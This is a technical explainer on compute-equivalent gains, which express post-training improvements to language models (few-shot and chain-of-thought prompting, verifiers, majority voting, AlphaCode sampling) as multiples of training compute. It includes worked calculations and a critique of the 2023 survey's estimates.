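# Compute-equivalent gains as a measure of post-training improvements to AI models

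## What a compute-equivalent gain is and how it is calculated

A compute-equivalent gain expresses how much a technique improves an AI model as a multiple of the model's training computation. A gain of 5 means that the developer would have needed five times as much training computation to reach the same score without the technique. Researchers mostly apply the measure to large language models and to techniques added after the main training, such as a better prompt, access to a search engine, a program that lets the model retry, or a way of picking the best of many answers.

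Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which also surveys techniques for improving models after training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses it to compare training algorithms. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, calls it a standard way of quantifying algorithmic innovations. The measure is also useful in policy, because some laws set requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A model just below the threshold can still improve after training, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators could allow for this with a safety buffer in "equivalent pre-training compute".

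### Training compute and benchmark scores

During pre-training, a language model processes a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Post-training is everything after that. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Davidson and colleagues define a post-training enhancement as any technique that improves a model after its main training at a small fraction of the original training cost. This definition includes prompts, which don't change the parameters.

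Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Many developers do not publish this figure, but outsiders can estimate it with a standard rule. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) states the rule as 6 × N × T, where N is the number of parameters in use and T is the number of tokens processed in training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. If two models processed the same number of tokens, the ratio of their training compute is the ratio of their parameter counts, and many published gains are one parameter count divided by another. Training compute does not include inference compute, which is the number of FLOP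 a trained model uses each time it answers. Inference compute grows when the model reasons at greater length or produces several answers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the percentage of correct answers. Compute-equivalent gains rely on the fact that scores tend to rise with training compute. Denain (2025) plotted the two against each other in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored little or no better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the rise was around 17 points, though the trend was much noisier.

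Individual models can score far above or below the trend. In the GPQA Diamond data that Epoch AI published with the plot, the original GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2, released a year later, scored 43% with about a sixteenth as much compute. Some of the scatter comes from better training methods in newer models, and some from differences in post-training.

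*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the upper edge of the scores that post-trained models reach at each level of pre-training compute. This edge follows an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. The scores of models straight out of pre-training tracked compute less closely, and models with more compute quite often scored below those with less. The gap between the two groups was small on a test of knowledge and large on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

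Calculating any compute-equivalent gain requires a baseline curve, which relates training compute to score for models without the enhancement. A curve drawn through raw pre-trained models will probably be less reliable than one drawn through models with ordinary post-training, and on some tasks it will be much lower.

### The definition

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Five more points on a mathematics test may reflect a bigger or smaller advance than five more points on a reading test, and some benchmarks do not use percentages at all. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit and chose training compute, since it tracks general capability fairly well. Their calculation has four steps:

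1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C and without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same training compute C and with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C', the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide C' by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

If an enhanced model with 10^24 FLOP of training scores as well as an unenhanced one with 5 × 10^24, the gain is 5.

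The definition assumes compute-optimal training, in which the developer balances model size and data to get the best performance from a given amount of compute. Otherwise, C' would include compute that a better-planned training run could have done without. The gain also depends on the model family, because scores rise with compute at different rates in different families.

More training compute tends to improve performance on a wide range of tasks, whereas an enhancement such as a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else. A gain of 5 on one benchmark therefore does not make an enhancement as useful as five times the training compute.

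### The lower-bound method

The third step is the difficult one because it requires the score of a model that usually does not exist. Davidson and colleagues used results from other people's papers instead of running experiments, so in most cases they calculated only a lower bound. They searched each paper for a smaller model that had the enhancement and beat a larger model that lacked it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller one's is a lower bound on the gain.

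Suppose a 10-billion-parameter model scores 62% with a new prompting technique, and a 100-billion-parameter model from the same family scores 60% without it. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the larger model used ten times as much training compute. A model without the technique would need even more compute to score 62%, so the technique's compute-equivalent gain is above 10.

Davidson and colleagues compare models with the same architecture and training method where possible, but 2 of their 13 estimates compare models from different families. When the smaller model narrowly fails to beat the larger one, they use the ratio as a rough point estimate instead of a bound.

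The bound can only equal a ratio between the sizes of available models. Google's PaLM family came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the possible ratios are about 8, 9 and 67. An enhancement with a true gain of 60 on the smallest PaLM model would be recorded as "above 8", and the highest bound possible within the family is about 67. The figures 9, 26 and 67, which are ratios between sizes of PaLM or GPT-3, each appear more than once in the survey.

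The estimated gain is also a lower bound only for the model family as its developer trained it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 training tokens per parameter in some experiments, following a 2022 recommendation for compute-optimal training. The largest GPT-3 model had fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version had about 45. The largest model therefore did worse than a well-balanced model with the same compute would have done. This makes it easier to beat, so the supposed lower bound can be higher than the true gain. Davidson and colleagues concede that the same imbalance in PaLM led them to overestimate one of their gains.

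### The curve-fit method

If a paper reports baseline scores at three or more scales, and a simple curve fits them well, one can estimate the gain directly. Let f be the baseline curve, which gives a score for each amount of training compute, and let P be the score of the enhanced model and C its training compute. Then

gain = f⁻¹(P) / C

Here f⁻¹ is the inverse of the baseline curve. It gives the compute that an unenhanced model would need to reach a given score.

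The simplest baseline is a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. The formula then reduces to 10^(Δ/b), where Δ is the number of points the enhancement adds. If b is 10, an enhancement that adds 7 points is worth 10^0.7, or about 5x. If b is only 5, the same enhancement is worth 10^1.4, or about 25x. The table also includes the two slopes Denain found and a nearly flat baseline.

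| Baseline rise per tenfold compute | Value of a 7-point improvement |
| --- | --- |
| 17 points (MATH Level 5) | about 2.6x |
| 12 points (GPQA Diamond) | about 3.8x |
| 10 points | about 5x |
| 5 points | about 25x |
| 2 points | about 3,200x |

The enhancement is the same in every row. Halving the slope of the baseline squares the gain, as doubling the improvement would. The gain therefore depends on the baseline as much as on the enhancement, and a very high gain may only mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on that benchmark. If the baseline never reaches the enhanced score, the gain is undefined. This happens with some scaffolds (programs around a model that let it use tools, keep notes and retry), because a language model cannot do the tasks without one.

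Small errors in the scores can also cause large errors in the gain. The standard errors in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond data are mostly between 2 and 4 points. If the baseline slope is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, an error of 3 points in the enhanced score changes the gain by a factor of about 1.8. If the slope is 5 points, the factor is about 4.

A straight line also cannot fit the whole range of scores, because no score exceeds 100%. Suppose the baseline is instead an S-curve from 0 to 100%, of the general kind that Zhang and colleagues fitted, and rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest. An enhancement that lifts a model from 50% to 57% is then still worth about 5x, but one that lifts a model from 90% to 97% is worth about 1,600x. Extending a straight line from the middle of the curve would therefore underestimate gains near the top, and using a line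 fitted to the flat part of the curve would overestimate gains in the middle.

Davidson and colleagues warn that benchmarks often have plateaus and that readers should take such estimates "with a grain of salt". One of their straight-line fits gave a gain above a million, which they attribute to an inadequate model of scaling. Several of their other estimates rest on lines through only two points, fewer than the three their method requires.

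### Gains that change with scale

So far the gain has been the extra compute that an unenhanced model would need to catch up with an enhanced one. One could equally ask how much compute the enhancement saves while the score stays the same. Davidson and colleagues note that both definitions are valid and that they give different values if the gain varies with scale. Invented scores show how:

| Training compute | Score without enhancement | Score with enhancement |
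| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | 30% | 32% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 40% | 47% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50% | 62% |

At 10^24 FLOP, the enhanced model scores 47%. An unenhanced model would need about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match that, so matching upward gives a gain of 5. The unenhanced model scores 40% at 10^24 FLOP. An enhanced model reaches that score with about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so saving downward gives a gain of only about 2.9. For the other two rows, matching upward gives 1.6 at the smallest scale and 16 at the largest. These figures would all agree if the enhancement were worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* calls such progress scale-invariant, meaning that the gain in capability at a fixed training budget does not depend on the size of that budget.

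Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by treating the gain as a function of compute. They measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old one. If the old algorithm uses compute C, the new one needs C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain at that scale, not the baseline curve. They trained small models of two designs, the Transformer, on which today's large language models are built, and the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

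Growth in the gains also depended on the choice of reference. In their extrapolation, the gains for the same sequence of ever larger models grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but don't grow when measured against an ordinary modern Transformer.

Their experiments concern pre-training algorithms, so they don't show how the gain from a prompt or a search tool varies with scale. Such gains may also vary, since Davidson and colleagues observe that larger models often benefit more from post-training enhancements. They calculated each gain at the scale used in the original paper and avoided extrapolating to larger models. They also point out that if gains generally grow with scale, comparisons between enhancements tested at different scales are biased.

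### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues analysed fourteen examples of post-training enhancements, which they sorted into five categories, some of them overlapping:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something external, such as a web browser or a calculator.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that the model receives, for example by adding solved examples.
- Scaffolding enhancements structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
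- Solution choice enhancements generate several candidate answers and select one, sometimes with a verifier, a model trained to rate candidates.
- Data enhancements produce more or better data for fine-tuning.

For each enhancement they took data from a single paper, usually the one that had introduced it.

The compute-equivalent gain excludes the compute needed to make and run the improvement, which is estimated separately. Fine-tuning compute is expressed as a share of the original training compute. Toolformer, a model that learned to call a search engine and other tools, needed about 10^19 FLOP of fine-tuning on top of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP of training, or roughly 0.1%. Inference compute is expressed as a multiple of what an answer required before the improvement. Someone who wants to demonstrate a capability once can ignore a hundredfold increase in inference compute, but a company with millions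 of users cannot. Neither figure includes human labour, such as the 800,000 labels that one technique relied on, which come to about 1,100 hours of work at five seconds each.

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5x. "Some" exceeded 20x according to the abstract, and "many" according to the executive summary. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a short web version of the study, puts the typical range at 5x to 30x on relevant benchmarks. The one-time compute needed for an enhancement was typically below 1% of training compute and reached about 10% at most. Inference compute often did not change, but for some techniques it rose a hundredfold or more. The largest increase was 200x, for a verifier that rates 100 candidates.

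"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" considers every qualifying pair of a smaller enhanced model and a larger unenhanced one on each benchmark and, with some exceptions, keeps the pair with the highest gain. When a study has several unenhanced baselines, the paper uses the best of them, which lowers the gain. It discards pairs with more than one enhancement when the aim is to isolate a single one, and it uses the largest fine-tuning dataset when a study tried several sizes. It also excludes benchmarks of fairness or safety and those graded by another language model.

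Keeping the highest pair has some justification, because the highest of several correct lower bounds is the most informative. But scores contain random error, and an enhancement can work better at one scale than at another, so the highest pair will tend to be one that benefited from random error or a favourable scale.

The headline figures, including "most gains exceed 5x", also tend to come from the benchmarks where a technique did best. The survey's summary table lists a gain above 26x for adding solved examples to a prompt. That figure comes from one benchmark, with only a note that the gain is lower on others. On two of those it was about 2x.

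Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the results they surveyed had also been through an earlier selection, by the researchers who proposed each technique. Those researchers may prefer benchmarks on which their technique does well. They are also more likely to include a comparison with larger models if it makes the technique look good, and without that comparison the gain cannot be calculated. Davidson and colleagues do not have high confidence in any individual estimate, but they argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate. Together, they say, the estimates indicate that cheap improvements can be equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by one or two orders of magnitude.

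I think that is only partly convincing, and the difficulty is one of direction.

Pooling the estimates cancels errors that go in both directions, but favourable benchmarks, lucky pairs and undertrained large models all push the estimates up. Gaps between available model sizes push them down, because a lower bound can be well below the real gain. With one paper per technique, the survey cannot show which effect is larger. For chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step, the survey also checked a second paper with different models and benchmarks. The gain there was 2 or less, compared with about 9 in the first paper.

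## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways. A developer can therefore sample many answers and submit only the most promising one. Developers usually choose it with a verifier, a set of automatic tests, or a majority vote.

### A verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. As a baseline, they fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of the problems with written solutions and took one answer to each test problem. Their alternative has four steps:

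1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the training problems. Two passes through the data are enough, because with longer training its solutions become too similar to one another.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one correct or incorrect according to its final answer.
3. Train a second copy of the model to predict these labels. This is the verifier, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct.
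4. Sample 100 solutions to each test problem and submit the one that the verifier rates highest.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, but the verifier did not help when the training set was small.

In their introduction and conclusion, Cobbe and colleagues compare this improvement to a 30x increase in model size. Davidson and colleagues report a compute-equivalent gain of over 26x from the same two models. All GPT-3 models processed the same number of tokens, so this lower bound is the ratio of the two models' parameter counts. With 175 billion and 6 billion parameters, the ratio would be 29. But the "6B" model is probably the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which gives a ratio of 26, and Davidson and colleagues use 6.7 billion elsewhere in the survey. If so, 26 is the more accurate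 ratio. It may still be too high as a lower bound, because the largest GPT-3 model had so little training data for its size.

The baseline also improved fairly slowly with model size. The fine-tuned 6B model solved about 21% of the test problems, and Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80%. A straight line between those two points rises by a little under 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, so a gain of 26x corresponds to about 14 points.

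Training the verifier took little compute, because it processed about 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion in GPT-3's original training. If the generator and verifier are the same size, using them takes roughly 200 times as much inference compute as generating a single answer, because the generator writes 100 solutions and the verifier reads all of them.

### Feedback on every step

A verifier trained only on final answers will sometimes learn to approve bad reasoning, because a flawed solution can reach the right answer by luck. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared this method, called outcome supervision, with process supervision, which trains the verifier on a label for each step. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K. The solutions chosen were mostly wrong ones that the current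 verifier had rated highly, because these were the most informative to correct.

The resulting verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps, each rated 95%, therefore scores about 60%. The best process-supervised verifier, which Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned from GPT-4, selected correct solutions to 78.2% of the test problems.

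Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 8x from process supervision. They use results from smaller models, which had roughly 200 times less pre-training compute. At that scale, process supervision improved the score by about 8 points over the best outcome-supervised verifier, from 52% to 60%. The large outcome-supervised verifier scored 72%, so 200 times more compute was worth 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth

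200^(8/20) ≈ 8.3

This line goes through only two points, and the result is sensitive to small errors. An improvement of 6 points would give a gain of 4.9x, and one of 10 points would give 14x.

The two ends of the line differ in training labels as well as compute. The best small outcome-supervised verifier learned from labels that the large process-supervised verifier had produced. The large outcome-supervised verifier learned from automatic checks of the final answer, which Lightman and colleagues found to be a noticeably worse source of labels in their small-scale experiments. With better labels, the large model would probably have scored higher, making the line steeper and the estimated gain smaller.

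The step labels for the small process-supervised verifiers also came from the large verifier, which was trained on the human labels. This kept the experiment affordable, but a developer working on its largest model has no bigger model to do the labelling. In the large-scale results, which used human labels directly, process supervision added about 6 points, or 5x on the same line. That comparison is also flawed, because the two large verifiers had different training sets and the outcome-supervised one had about ten times as many solutions.

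Developers have since found ways to avoid most of the human labour. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), a method called Math-Shepherd rates a step by sampling continuations from it and checking how often they reach the right answer. This replaces human work with compute, and a measure that counts only fine-tuning would leave that compute out.

### AlphaCode

For programming problems, a computer can run each candidate answer to check whether it works. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, built a system that writes many programs for each problem and discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement. It then groups the remaining programs by their behaviour and submits up to ten. A problem counts as solved if any submission passes a set of hidden tests.

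Davidson and colleagues derive two gains from AlphaCode. The first, about 6x, is for six techniques that they describe in their summary table as ways of choosing which solutions to submit. With 1,000 samples per problem, a 300-million-parameter model using all six techniques solved 7.5% of the problems, while a 1-billion-parameter model using none of them solved 6.7%. The larger model was trained with about 6.5 times as much compute.

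Only one of the six techniques, grouping programs, selects among answers. The other five change how the model is fine-tuned. Those five raised the larger model's score from 6.7% to 12.4%, and adding grouping changed it to 12.2%. The baseline already included the filter on example tests. At this number of samples, the 6x gain therefore comes from better fine-tuning rather than better selection.

The second estimate is for sampling alone. The 300-million-parameter model with a million samples per problem outperformed a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000 samples, when both had the other enhancements. The larger model used about 108 times as much training compute (Davidson and colleagues write 102, but their inputs give 108), so the gain from a thousandfold increase in samples is over 100x.

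### Majority voting

The simplest way to choose is to submit the most common final answer. This needs no verifier or tests, but it only works when different solutions can end in the same answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option.

Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, estimate a gain of only 1.4x to 2x for majority voting. They wrote this unfinished analysis for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, and warn that it contains a lot of guesswork. Their figures for voting come from two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. PaLM was trained with about seven times as much compute as LaMDA. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, voting raised LaMDA's score by 10.6 points. When neither model used voting, PaLM scored 39.4 points higher than LaMDA. The gain is therefore 7^(10.6/39.4), or about 1.7x. The same calculation gives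 2x on two other sets of mathematics problems and 1.4x to 1.5x on two sets of science questions.

Voting looks far weaker than the verifier, which had a gain of over 26x on the same benchmark. But most of the difference comes from the baselines. Between LaMDA and PaLM, scores on GSM8K rose by the equivalent of 47 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with just under 10 points for the fine-tuned GPT-3 models. The two improvements can be converted with either slope:

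| Improvement on GSM8K | With the GPT-3 slope | With the LaMDA–PaLM slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier, about 14 points | about 26x | about 2x |
| Majority voting, 10.6 points | about 13x | about 1.7x |

Both slopes are imperfect measurements. LaMDA and PaLM belong to different families, so some of PaLM's advantage may come from better data or design, which would make voting's gain look too small. The GPT-3 slope relies on a long extrapolation and an undertrained large model, which would make the verifier's gain look too large.

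Lightman and colleagues compared voting directly with two kinds of verifier. In their large-scale experiment, the outcome-supervised verifier was only slightly better than voting, while the process-supervised one was much better than both. They also tested all three methods on recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question. Voting beat the outcome-supervised verifier by 80% to 69% in calculus and by smaller margins in chemistry and physics, but lost by 33% to 49% on harder competition problems. The process-supervised verifier scored highest in every subject, although each exam had only 45 to 84 questions.

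Lifland and colleagues also adjust the survey's figures for a hypothetical "average task", since a verifier trained on mathematics won't help much elsewhere. They lower the gain to about 20x for the verifier, 5x for process supervision and 3x for AlphaCode's six techniques. The adjusted figures are rough judgements, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the average task is not well defined.

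### When inference is not free

The inference compute that a compute-equivalent gain leaves out matters more for repeated sampling than for most other enhancements:

| Method | Gain | Increase in inference compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier with 100 candidates | over 26x | 200x |
| Process supervision instead of outcome supervision | about 8x | none, if a verifier is already in use |
| AlphaCode's six techniques | about 6x | less than 2x |
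| AlphaCode with a million samples instead of 1,000 | over 100x | about 1,000x |
| Majority voting | 1.4x to 2x | one full answer per vote |

The increases in the table are relative to the same model without the method, but someone deciding which model to train would want to compare the small model with the large one it replaces. A model needs about 2 × N FLOP to process a token when answering, where N is the number of parameters, so an answer from the 175B model takes 26 times as much compute as one from the small GPT-3 model. Using the verifier multiplies the small model's compute per answer by 200, to about 8 times that of the large model.

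The small model saves about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training. If each solution is 200 tokens long, the extra inference uses up this saving after about 650 million answers. AlphaCode's small model with a million samples uses about 33 times as much inference compute per problem as the 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000 samples. If each program is 500 tokens long, the extra inference uses up the training saving much sooner, after roughly 235,000 problems.

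The verifier's gain would also be smaller if both models used the same amount of inference compute. Cobbe and colleagues let the 175B model generate only one answer, but it could have generated seven and chosen the most common one with the compute the small model used to generate and rate 100 candidates.

Several researchers have tried to estimate how much inference compute can generally substitute for training compute. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares a number of techniques. It estimates that when answers are easy to check, repeated sampling could reduce the training compute needed by up to about three orders of magnitude, while increasing inference compute by about six. The possible reduction is much smaller when answers are hard to check.

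Snell and colleagues (2024) made an influential early comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They gave a small model extra inference compute and compared it with a model about 14 times larger, using the same total compute for both. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and the same amount of training data, the small model can use k times as much inference compute per answer as it normally would, where

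k = M + 3(M − 1) × T/A

Here T is the number of training tokens, and A is the number of tokens the model would normally process answering questions over its lifetime. With M = 14 and A equal to T, the small model can use 53 times its normal inference compute. This multiple falls to 18 if A is ten times T, and rises to about 400 if A is a tenth of T. A rarely used model can therefore do far more sampling per question than a popular one.

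Snell and colleagues found that, with extra inference, the small model could beat the larger one on mathematics problems that the small model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pre-training was usually the better use of compute. The exchange rate between inference and pre-training compute thus depends on the difficulty of the task and the number of questions the model will answer. Today's reasoning models put much of their extra inference into a single long chain of thought, but the same trade-off applies.

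### Recognising a correct answer

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, at least one of 100 attempts is correct 99.4% of the time, but this is of little use without a way to identify the correct answer.

In results collected by Lifland and colleagues, an OpenAI coding model solved 47% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, on its first attempt. For 92% of the problems, at least one of 100 attempts was correct. CodeT, a method in which the model writes its own tests and uses them to pick a program, reached 66%. That is about two fifths of the improvement possible if a correct program were picked whenever there was one.

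Majority voting fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and drawing more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win. A verifier can do better because it can choose a correct answer that is rare among the samples. The process-supervised verifier of Lightman and colleagues regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time.

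But a larger pool of candidates also gives a verifier more chances to make a mistake. Cobbe and colleagues found that performance improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A small verifier also worked surprisingly well with a large generator, and they suspect that verifiers often rely on rough heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Verifiers may also do worse on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing step-level verifiers typically fail to generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH.

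*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned verifier, which predicts whether a step is correct, from a programmatic check, which tests the step against a fixed rule. A programmatic check is harder to fool, but it can still be incomplete. Li and colleagues found false positive rates of 30% to 60% in earlier datasets of programming problems, meaning that many wrong programs passed all the tests. They reduced the rate to 4% in their own dataset by adding more tests.

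Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined the consequences in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. Suppose a model keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. Each program is correct with probability p, correct programs always pass, and incorrect ones pass with probability q. The chance that the accepted program is correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so even unlimited sampling cannot improve the result. If q is 5%, a model with p at 20% ends up with a correct program 83% of the time, and a model with p at 1% does so 17% of the time. If the tests were perfect, q would be zero and both models would always succeed eventually.

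Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models also produced more false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. They conclude that a weak enough model cannot match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one, no matter how many times it is resampled. If a wrong program does more harm than no program, it can be best to stop sampling even earlier. The optimal number of samples was sometimes below 10 under assumptions they consider realistic.

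The optimum can be so low partly because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose q is 5% and half the problems are easy, with p at 50%, while the rest are hard, with p at 1%. After five attempts, the model has an accepted program for nearly all the easy problems, and about 95% of those programs are correct. After that, almost all newly accepted programs are for hard problems, and five out of six of those are wrong.

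This limits how far a gain from repeated sampling can be extrapolated. AlphaCode's smallest model overtook a model trained with about 100 times as much compute, but another thousandfold increase in samples would not necessarily match another hundredfold increase in training compute. If the tests are imperfect, the smallest model may be unable to match some larger models, no matter how many samples it generates.

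## Prompting: how an estimate of 9x fell below 2x

A better prompt can improve a model's answers without further training or repeated sampling. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for two techniques that add solved examples to the prompt.

Few-shot prompting gives the model a few questions with their answers before the real question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The prompt gives the problem and its answer, 11, without the reasoning. It then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. In the illustration, the model answers 27, which is wrong.

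Chain-of-thought prompting also includes the reasoning in the example: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. With this prompt, the model writes out its own steps for the apples (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9) and gets the right answer. A simpler version leaves out the examples and tells the model to think step by step.

### Few-shot prompting

The survey's few-shot gains of about 2x and over 26x are based on results from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. On CoQA, a reading comprehension test, the 6.7-billion-parameter model given several examples beat the 13-billion-parameter model given none. On PhysicalQA, it beat the 13B model given one example. Each of these comparisons gives a gain of about 2x. The gain of over 26x comes from SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks on which the 6.7B model with examples beat the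 175B model without any.

The few-shot prompts for SuperGLUE contained 32 examples per task, but the 6.7B model needed only one example to beat the 175B model with none. A single example is unlikely to teach a model much about language and probably just shows it what kind of answer the test requires. If so, the 26x figure mostly reflects how badly the 175B model did without that information.

Lifland and colleagues found similar variation on other tasks, with gains above 200x in two cases and between 1x and 2x in six. They still use 26x for their hypothetical average task, noting that SuperGLUE combines several tests. A typical figure from the other eight cases would be below 2x.

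Few-shot prompting needs no training, but the model has to read the examples every time it answers a question. In three cases that Davidson and colleagues checked, this increased inference compute by 5 to 50 times.

### The first chain-of-thought estimate

Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on five sets of mathematics problems, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include reasoning. On GSM8K and MAWPS, the 62B model with chain-of-thought prompting beat the 540B model without it. All PaLM models were trained on 780 billion tokens, so the 540B model used about 8.7 times (540/62) as much training compute as the 62B model, which is the source of the 9x estimate.

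The table shows all five benchmarks. The last column uses the curve-fit method instead, with a straight line through the 62B and 540B baseline scores. This method is rougher, but it also covers benchmarks where the smaller model did not overtake the larger one.

| Benchmark | 62B without reasoning | 62B with reasoning | 540B without reasoning | Gain at 62B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 9.6% | 29.9% | 17.9% | about 200x |
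| MAWPS | 61.8% | 80.3% | 79.2% | about 10x |
| ASDiv | 58.7% | 61.9% | 72.1% | about 1.7x |
| SVAMP | 48.2% | 46.7% | 69.4% | about 0.9x |
| AQuA | 25.6% | 22.4% | 25.2% | undefined |

The 9x estimate therefore comes from the two most favourable of the five benchmarks. On SVAMP and AQuA, the prompt lowered the 62B model's score. AQuA has no meaningful gain because, without the prompt, the larger model did no better than the smaller one, and both scored close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

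Wei and colleagues also used five commonsense benchmarks. The same calculation gives about 250x on Sports Understanding, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence about sport is plausible, and between 1.6x and 5.4x on the other four. The median of the nine usable figures from the mathematics and commonsense benchmarks is about 3x.

The highest estimate in the survey for chain-of-thought prompting, over 67x, comes from a task in which the model joins the last letters of two names, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The 8B PaLM model solved about 18% of these with the prompt and 2.6% without it. The 540B model, which is 67 times larger, solved only 7.6% without the prompt. On a harder version with three or four names, PaLM failed at every size without the prompt, so we can't estimate from the baseline how much training compute would be needed to match the prompt's effect.

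Wei and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task requires several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and "the scaling curve is relatively flat". A flat curve also inflates the compute-equivalent gain, so the technique tends to do best on the benchmarks where the gain is most overstated.

The effect also depends heavily on model size. On GSM8K, the prompt lowered the 8B model's score from 4.9% to 4.1%, but raised the 540B model's from 17.9% to 56.9%. Extending the straight line from the table gives a gain of about 26,000x at 540B, but this estimate is unreliable because it assumes the baseline would keep rising at the same slow rate over four more orders of magnitude of compute.

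Reasoning makes the output longer, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it increases inference compute by up to ten times. At that upper limit, the 62B model with reasoning uses about as much compute per question as the 540B model without it. But extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Wei and colleagues had a 137B model write a row of dots before its answer, it solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems. The same model solved 6.5% with ordinary few-shot prompting and 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting.

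### The second estimate

Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with data from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That study examined whether a model's written reasoning is what leads to its answer, and it reported scores with and without reasoning for models of several sizes. The models were chat assistants, and the prompt told them to think step by step but included no worked examples.

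The second estimate applies to a 52B model and uses a straight line from its baseline score to that of a 175B model:

| Benchmark | Gain at 52B |
| --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 1.2x |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 1.3x |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1.4x |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 1.4x |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 1.5x |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 1.7x |
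| HellaSwag (text completion) | 2x |
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.05x |

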